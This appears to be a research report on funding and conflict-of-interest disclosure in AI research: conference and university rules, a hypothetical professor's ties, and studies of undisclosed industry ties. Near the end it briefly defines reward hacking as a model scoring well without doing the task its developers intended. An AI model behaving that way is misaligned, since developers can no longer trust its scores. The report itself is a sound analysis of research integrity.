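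NeurIPS (2020) required authors to include a funding disclosure and a statement of the work's broader impact in the final version of an accepted paper. It no longer requires a separate section on broader impact, but it has kept the funding disclosure. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to disclose support for the work itself, including donated hardware and cloud computing, and financial relationships outside the work that others could think influenced it, however small the payment. Both disclosures cover the 36 months before submission.

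In its 2020 *Funding Transparency Statement*, NeurIPS asked authors to disclose "interactions" with relevant organisations. It now asks for "financial relationships", which is clearer but could leave out an unpaid advisory post. Authors also no longer have to declare an organisation they list as their primary affiliation, which is reasonable because readers see it at the top of the paper.

NeurIPS's examples of what to disclose include sabbaticals, part-time jobs, lecture fees and travel support, but not shares. Its disclosure question is broad enough to cover shares, but a hurried author might leave them out. The question also covers payments promised but not yet made, so a professor who has signed a contract to join a lab should probably declare it. A professor who is still negotiating might reasonably think there was nothing to declare.

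ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest when they submit a paper. It gives the example of industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product, which would include a lab paying for a study of its own model. Only the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, and an integrity chair see the disclosure, though the program chairs may share limited details with reviewers. The final paper must include a brief summary of the disclosure. A 2022 version of the rule also required disclosure at both stages, in more general terms.

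ICLR asks for the least disclosure in the paper itself. Its code of ethics tells researchers to report possible conflicts of interest, including those from funding, but its 2027 guidelines only recommend the ethics statement where authors could report them. The guidelines do require a statement about the use of AI, so a paper could disclose that its authors used a company's chatbot without disclosing that the company had paid them.

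A funding statement may also leave out what the company was allowed to do. In 2023 ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, asked authors to explain each funder's or employer's role in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to publish. Under that rule, an academic whose paper needed OpenAI's approval, as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol did, would have to disclose this if OpenAI had funded the work. At NeurIPS the academic could name OpenAI as a source of support without mentioning the approval.

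NeurIPS asks authors to disclose ties from the past three years, while Carnegie Mellon counts payments over 12 months. Consulting that ended two years ago might no longer appear on the university's form but would still belong in a NeurIPS paper. Consulting that ended four years ago would appear in neither, though it would have to be disclosed to a journal with a five-year rule. Longer periods catch more old ties, but unless authors give dates and amounts, a single lecture fee from years ago looks the same as a current contract.

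NeurIPS authors may post a preprint under their own names before review, but they need to include a funding statement only in the final version. The final version can come five months after submission, as at ICLR 2027, where authors submitted papers on 16 September 2026 and will send final versions in mid-February. By then, journalists may have reported a finding about a popular chatbot, and lawmakers may have quoted it. A conference could fix this by requiring the statement in any preprint that carries the authors' names.

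### Conflict lists for assigning reviewers

Conferences also ask about conflicts, separately from the funding statement, so they can assign reviewers. Authors and reviewers list their employers and close colleagues on OpenReview, a website that manages submissions, and the system uses these lists to avoid assigning papers to reviewers with ties to the authors.

NeurIPS identifies conflicts of interest from the last three years of each person's career history, including part-time consulting and sabbaticals. It also counts family members, doctoral supervisors and students, and recent co-authors as conflicts. ICML also looks back three years, but asks people to list an institution only when they have a genuine conflict with it. It generally asks them to record recent collaborations under the colleague's name.

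These lists can stop a lab's employees from reviewing a paper by someone on its payroll. They do not cover gifts or credits and do not appear in the paper. Career histories on OpenReview are public, however, so a reader who checks them might find a consulting post that the authors did not declare.

### One professor's four ties

A hypothetical professor owns 2% of a private start-up that, like Gray Swan AI, tests AI models. A frontier lab pays her $30,000 a year for consulting and gives her university group $100,000 with no conditions, plus $50,000 in credits to use its model. She then publishes a paper on how easily users can get past that model's safeguards.

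Suppose she works at Carnegie Mellon and has a federal grant for a different project. She must report her shares because the start-up is private, and her consulting because the $30,000 fee is more than $5,000. She does not report the gift, which came through the university, and she reports the credits only if the lab gave them to her directly. The $150,000 that paid for the research may therefore not appear on the form.

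The university must then decide whether her interests affect her research. The federal agency will probably not learn of them, because its grant did not fund this paper. If she had no grant or other sponsored research, the university might not ask her for a disclosure form.

She would have to disclose more to Stanford. Her 2% stake is too small to need advance approval unless she founded the company or sits on its board, but she would have to include it in her yearly report. Her consulting on model testing would probably need approval because it overlaps with her research, and she would have to disclose it again in connection with the gift. At Berkeley, the $100,000 would count as a sponsored award if it paid for testing the lab's proprietary model. Her consulting would take only 12 days at $2,500 a day, well within the 39-day limit.

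The table follows her ties under Carnegie Mellon's rules, and then through ICML and NeurIPS.

| Tie | University | Federal agency | ICML's program chairs | Readers of a final NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the start-up | Conflict staff | Only if the university finds a conflict with the funded project | Yes, if it could seem to influence the paper | Yes, if she realises that shares count |
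| $30,000 a year in consulting | Conflict staff and department head | As above, or if a grant application asks about it | Yes | Yes, usually without the amount |
| $100,000 gift | The staff who accept gifts, and the department | Probably not | Yes | Yes, usually without the amount |
| $50,000 in credits | Conflict staff, if she received them directly | Only if a grant application asks about them | Yes | Yes, usually without the amount |

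The table omits peer reviewers because they normally don't learn about any of these ties. NeurIPS explained in 2020 that it withheld this information from them to keep authors anonymous.

NeurIPS requires authors to name the source of money but not the amount. If investors valued the start-up at $200 million, the professor's stake would be worth $4 million on paper, more than 130 times her yearly consulting fee. A reader would see two company names and might assume that the lab mattered more because it made the model in the paper. Universities could ask professors to publish the size of such stakes in broad bands, which would tell readers more without revealing exact sums.

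### When an author leaves out a tie

Nearly all of these rules depend on honest reporting. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest/Commitment Policy* (1988) calls university members the first and most important line of defence and rejects a quasi-judicial system for monitoring them. The university lists extra training as one consequence for researchers who fail to disclose.

Conferences threaten heavier penalties. If an author breaches its code of ethics, NeurIPS can withdraw the paper's published status and inform the author's university. It sets out the funding statement separately from that code, so it is unclear whether omitting a tie would lead to the same penalties. ICML can reject submissions, punish authors and keep a list of offenders' names, which it may share with other conferences and journals. ICLR reserves the right to refuse work at any point for violating its code.

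A conference must detect an omission before it can punish anyone, but its organisers see only what authors tell them and what they can find in public. The best records are at the university, which may know about an author's shares, but Carnegie Mellon limits access to its reports to people who need to know.

Medicine has a partial solution. US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. Reporters at the *New York Times* and ProPublica could use the database to compare the companies' reports with the papers of José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. He resigned in 2018, days after they reported that he had left industry payments out of dozens of articles.

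AI companies do not have to publicly report their payments to professors. Undisclosed ties in AI papers usually come to light only when someone compares a paper with other public sources, which researchers have begun to do systematically. A lab could make this easier by publishing a yearly list of the academics it pays and the groups it supports, including those that receive credits. Labs already have this information, and those that want outsiders to trust the research they fund have some reason to publish it.

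### Whether disclosure is worth the trouble

Professors complain that disclosure takes too much time, which is a fair complaint about universities. The professor in the example would report her fee as both a financial interest and an outside activity, update the reports every year, and tell her department head. If her consulting and research overlapped, she would also consult the conflict staff and tell her team. Universities could collect the information once and share it among the offices that need it.

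The complaint that disclosure takes too much work is weaker against conferences, whose statements usually take a few lines. NeurIPS has required a disclosure statement for six years, but it dropped the broader-impact section that it also required in 2020. Authors who keep a current list of ties on a personal website can copy from it for each paper.

A more serious objection is that disclosure can make bias worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than when they weren't told about the conflict.

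This is good evidence that a warning alone doesn't protect people who have to rely on an adviser. It applies less directly to research, because the estimators could not check the advice, while other researchers can examine a paper's method and repeat a test if the model is still available. A policymaker who reads only the summary is in a position closer to that of the estimators.

Readers also find it hard to decide how much to discount research with disclosed company funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in 2012 that American doctors trusted a drug trial less when its summary named a company as the funder, and that they discounted rigorous trials about as much as poor ones. A careful safety researcher who uses company credits could lose readers' trust in the same way. This gives authors a reason to resent the disclosure rule, or to evade it if they are less honest.

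Reviewers may not use conflict disclosures even when they see them. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave some reviewers the authors' disclosures and found that this did not change how they rated the manuscripts. This suggests that NeurIPS loses little by hiding funding from reviewers, and that conferences should not expect peer review to correct for a conflict.

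The strongest evidence for disclosure concerns the literature as a whole. Knowing which drug trials companies had sponsored allowed researchers to show that those trials favour the sponsor more often. If AI papers omit their funders, nobody can run the same comparison on safety tests. A single funding statement may help a paper's reader very little but still be useful to someone who later compares 500 papers.

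Disclosure can also affect which ties people accept. In experiments published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Dan Hendrycks made a similar choice when he gave up his stake in Gray Swan after critics drew attention to it. Professors can give up shares or consulting more easily than model access, which they may need for their research.

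## Studies of industry ties in published research

Researchers measure industry ties from public sources, such as the employers and funders named in papers, professors' CVs and companies' announcements of grants. They have good evidence that ties are common in AI research and that authors often leave them out of their papers, though most of the evidence of omission comes from social media research and medicine. Nobody has shown that ties change the findings of AI papers, and the evidence that they affect the choice of topic is suggestive but mixed.

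### Company authors and funders at AI conferences

The largest count concerns natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers from the archive of the field's main association. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author employed by a company. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above one third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops.

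Bosten and Kleinberg call all of these papers conflicts of interest because, by their definition, any academic with a company affiliation has one. But their count includes papers that a professor with no company post wrote with a company's employee. It also includes 1,574 papers written only by company employees, who have no university duties that their company work could conflict with. Without those 1,574 papers, the share is 25%. The count misses papers by professors who list only a university but run their laboratories on company grants. Bosten and Kleinberg accept that other definitions are plausible, and they do not claim that every conflict does harm.

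Fewer papers have industry ties if researchers count only funding. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues looked for companies among the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The company figures are lower bounds because authors can omit a funder, and they exclude NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

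Authors can acknowledge a company without declaring a conflict of interest. From 2015 to 2019, about 20% of papers by purely academic teams at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR named a company in their acknowledgements. A text search of almost 11,000 papers from these conferences found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The other authors had not necessarily hidden anything, since thanking Google for a grant discloses it. But few people use acknowledgements to mention shares, consulting or a recent job. NeurIPS began requiring funding disclosures in 2020, after this period ended.

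Over the same five years, the share of papers by mixed teams of academics and company employees rose by about 3.8 percentage points a year. The share by purely academic teams fell by nearly as much, while the share by companies alone hardly changed.

Papers with company funding also attract more citations. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, they had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. This may be because companies provide money and computing power, or because they tend to support researchers who are already successful.

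Some of the paper's more striking claims are weaker. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. Because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, the 4,801 company-funded papers would have scored higher than the 25,190 with other funders even if both groups had the same pattern of citations.

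Gnewuch and colleagues also call company-funded research increasingly insular, because its authors cite other company-funded papers about 2% more than average. But authors with public funding, and those with no funding, favoured their own groups even more. They also treat a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

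### Professors with company money at four universities

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. They then widened the search to any financial tie at any point in a professor's career, including a company-funded doctorate, a consulting job or an internship. They reported separate figures for the 49 professors who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

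The table adds a range to their results. The lower end assumes none of the professors with too little information online had ties, and the upper end assumes all of them did.

| Group and tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, company grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All professors, any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
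| AI ethics authors, company grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| AI ethics authors, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The percentages for professors whose funding history is known are probably too high, because one line about a Google grant is enough to show that a professor received company money, while ruling it out requires a fairly complete CV. Still, at least 65% of the professors who wrote about AI ethics had received company money at some time, though for some that may have been a student internship many years earlier.

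Abdalla and Abdalla also found ties among people who shape public debate. They identified 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society, and ten had at least one author with past or present ties to these companies. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

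The title of Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* recalls Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris sought scientists to testify against limits on smoking. The tobacco industry's research council paid for plenty of sound science, but the lawyers who controlled its money rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies began funding research on AI ethics for similar reasons, as public opinion turned against the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* has since used the comparison in the debate over AI regulation.

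Abdalla and Abdalla accept several limits to their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that proved what they had intended, and nobody has comparable evidence about technology companies. They therefore do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, only that money can do so whatever the intention. They add that technology is widely thought to have done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Researchers may also need a company's permission to study its systems, but they never needed permission to study cigarettes.

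When Abdalla and Abdalla presented their work, some academics objected that peer review would protect research from its funders' influence. The two replied that public health researchers also had peer review and did not regard it as a solution.

OpenAI also differs from the tobacco companies in that it paid academics to study how to control dangerous AI systems, while the tobacco council's lawyers rejected research that assumed the product could be dangerous. A lab that admits this possibility can still prefer research on some dangers to research on others, so the tobacco comparison is more useful as a warning that companies may influence which dangers get studied than that they may deny the dangers.

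### Undeclared ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for undisclosed ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X in 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The articles were about social media, so the results are only a comparison for AI, though Meta, Google and Microsoft also build AI models.

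For each of the 1,210 authors, the researchers searched publication data and companies' grant announcements for company jobs, company funding or joint work with company employees. They counted ties that fell within the publishing journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. They checked every job and grant by hand against another source.

Only 20% of the articles showed a company tie anywhere in the text, including the authors' affiliations, the competing-interests statement and the acknowledgements. The outside records showed ties for 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. That is about 95 articles, or nearly a third of the sample. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) gives the same proportion. According to the Berkman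 Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all their social media articles and correct the record where authors broke the rules.

The 49% figure counts every article with at least one author who had an industry tie. Only 21% of authors had one, so the figure does not mean that companies pay half the field. If articles had three authors chosen at random, about half would include someone with a tie. Joint work was the most common type of tie, and a past paper with a Microsoft employee is a weaker reason for suspicion than a grant from Microsoft.

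Company support also went mostly to a few people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author was funded by or worked with each company, and found that the top 10% of authors had 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had ties. A journalist looking for an independent expert on social media will therefore have trouble finding one among the field's most prominent authors.

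The true share of articles with ties could be higher than 49%, because the search could not detect consulting, shares or unannounced gifts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded these academics. Many of the missing years probably belong to people already known to have ties, so adding them would raise the share of articles by less than one might expect from the 14% figure.

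The researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot check how they classified any article. They did publish a detailed list of their own industry ties. It includes conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 that named West but paid him nothing, and Microsoft's support for the research centre to which West and another author belong.

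Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* reports on an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports published in two leading medical journals in 2017. The analysis identified 118 authors who had received a total of $7.48 million from companies, and found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose such payments, even though medicine had decades of experience with competing-interests statements. Nobody appears to have run the same check on a large sample of AI safety papers. Disclosure could be better in AI safety, since NeurIPS asks for more than it did before 2020, but authors may not follow the rules.

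### How editors and reviewers bring the estimate to 80%

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that about 80% of high-profile research articles on social media have a tie to industry through an author, an editor or a reviewer.

Of the 80 academics identified as editors of 167 of the articles, 34% had a recent tie to one of the four companies. Counting these editors' ties raised the share of articles with a known tie from 49% to 66% (194 of 295). None of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie.

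Most reviewers are anonymous, but some agree to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found 82 named reviewers for 49 articles, and about 30% had recent ties. They assumed each of the remaining 101 articles had two anonymous reviewers who were as likely to have ties as the named ones. The chance that neither has a tie is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about half of those articles would have at least one reviewer with a tie. This simple calculation gives a total of 83%. Their published estimate is 79.9%, with a likely range of 74% to 85%.

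The result depends partly on how typical the named reviewers were. The table repeats the simple calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumed share of reviewers with ties | Articles with a tie through an author, editor or reviewer |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 21%, the same as authors | 79% |
| 30%, the same as named reviewers | 83% |

The remaining articles had no known ties among their authors or editors, so their reviewers might also have fewer ties than average. The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers' ties are independent. If an editor tends to choose both from the same circle, ties will cluster in fewer articles and the total will be lower. Using three reviewers instead of two would make the total higher. None of these changes would bring the figure below 66%, so the conclusion that most articles had a tie somewhere does not depend on reviewers.

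The more important assumption is that any tie makes an article less than independent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one article in five is likely to be free of industry influence, but they measured opportunities for influence, not its effects. An article that criticised Meta would count among the other four-fifths if the editor who accepted it had once had a Google grant. Editors can also have independent reasons for liking a study, and two reviewers rarely have the final say.

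They also found a more direct sign of a problem in how journals judge these articles. Editors with company ties handled work by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while editors without such ties never did. That was only about six articles, but journals normally expect editors to step aside from a co-author's work whether or not a company is involved.

### Which risks researchers leave out

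The closest study of which risks safety researchers choose to work on is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

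Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at universities. Their most cited safety work was on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, so their priorities may affect what academics consider important.

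Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas of risk that arise after AI systems are released. Among all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, they found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
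| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but about twice as much as universities on accuracy. A commercial motive could explain both, since customers leave a product that invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people. Companies and universities gave equally little attention to persuasion and flattery. None of the papers Strauss and colleagues found covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

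The differences rest on small numbers. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers on misinformation and nine on medicine. If companies had studied the eight areas as often as universities did, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67. Keywords are also a rough guide to a paper's subject. "Reward hacking", for example, counted as a behavioural risk, although it means a model scoring well without doing the task its developers intended.

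More importantly, the study compares companies with universities, not professors with and without company ties. It shows what companies prefer to study, and university researchers may share some of those preferences for their own reasons. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, also shifted attention to the models themselves, first at companies and later at universities. Academics also lack records of how people use AI products, so some may avoid questions about use because they cannot answer them.

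*Brainrot* (2026) argues that research has overlooked two risks of AI, addiction and the loss of skills that people stop practising. It gives five possible reasons, including companies' commercial incentives and their influence over academic research through money, computing power and hiring. But it says these reasons are based heavily on its authors' own perception and calls for further work to test them. At least one company was willing to pay for work on the effects of using chatbots, since OpenAI offered grants for outside research on AI and mental health in 2025.

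Other evidence on research topics is also mixed. In NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR papers from 2015 to 2019, company and academic authors mentioned words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "safety" about equally often. Authors can mention a word without studying the problem, but the comparison does not support the idea that company researchers ignore such concerns. Gnewuch and colleagues found that company-funded papers drew their citations from a slightly narrower range of subjects. Ten fields accounted for 77% of those papers' citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for papers with none.

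The evidence from social media research is stronger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by how much their references overlapped. Three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and the structure of social networks, had about as many company ties as the overall figure would predict. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the companies' interest in attributing harm to users' choices instead of product design.

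The pattern could still have several causes. A grant might persuade a researcher to change subject, or companies might choose people who already studied users, as in industrial selection. Companies might also share data more readily for one subject than the other. Researchers could separate the first two explanations by following academics before and after their first company grant. Their topics should shift after the grant if the money changes their interests, but stay the same while their output grows if companies only select. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar comparison for people who take a company affiliation.

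### Whether ties change findings

Researchers in other fields have directly compared the results of studies with and without industry ties. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2007 review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry money. They also cite a 2017 study which found that medical trials were more likely to report positive results when their lead researchers had financial ties to the drug's maker. In *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, Hiltner (2024) treats industry's effect on tobacco research as exhaustively documented.

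These results make bias in AI research plausible, but none of the AI studies tests for it. Bosten and Kleinberg leave the effect on findings to future work, and Abdalla and Abdalla infer influence from the existence of funding. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who have the most detailed evidence on ties, compared the articles' broad topics, not their conclusions.

The nearest evidence concerns how researchers analyze their data. In a 2025 article on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare how Meta's researchers judged good and bad effects of its platforms. Researchers usually call a result significant if, when there is no real effect, they would see one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10%.

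In the 2020 election project, by contrast, people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of a difference that large by chance was 1.5%, but the team raised it to 7.6% to allow for the number of outcomes it had tested, and reported the effect as not significant. The effect would have counted as significant under the limit Meta had used for well-being.

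The contrast is real but does not prove bias. A team that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance, so correcting for the number of tests is good practice. The academics also had more control over the election project than outsiders have over Meta's internal research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose this example to support their argument, and a fair test would compare the statistical thresholds used in every Meta study of benefits and harms.

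Other researchers often cannot replicate studies with industry ties. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* examined articles about technology platforms in three general scientific journals. Only 26% could be replicated at the time of the analysis, and 34% relied on special arrangements with companies that others could not repeat without permission. AI safety research based on private models has the same weakness.

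Comparing papers' results by who funded them, as researchers have done in medicine, would be harder for AI. Clinical trials usually test one treatment against another, so a reader can tell which result the drug's maker would prefer. Many AI papers propose a new method and report that it works, a result the researchers want but their funder may not care about. Researchers could start with a narrower question that many groups have studied, such as how easily users can get past a particular chatbot's safeguards. Raters who did not know who had funded each paper could score how badly the safeguards had failed, and the researchers could then compare papers funded by the chatbot's maker with the rest.

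If AI researchers omit ties as often as the social media researchers did, some company-funded papers would be counted as independent, and any difference between the two groups would look smaller than it really was.
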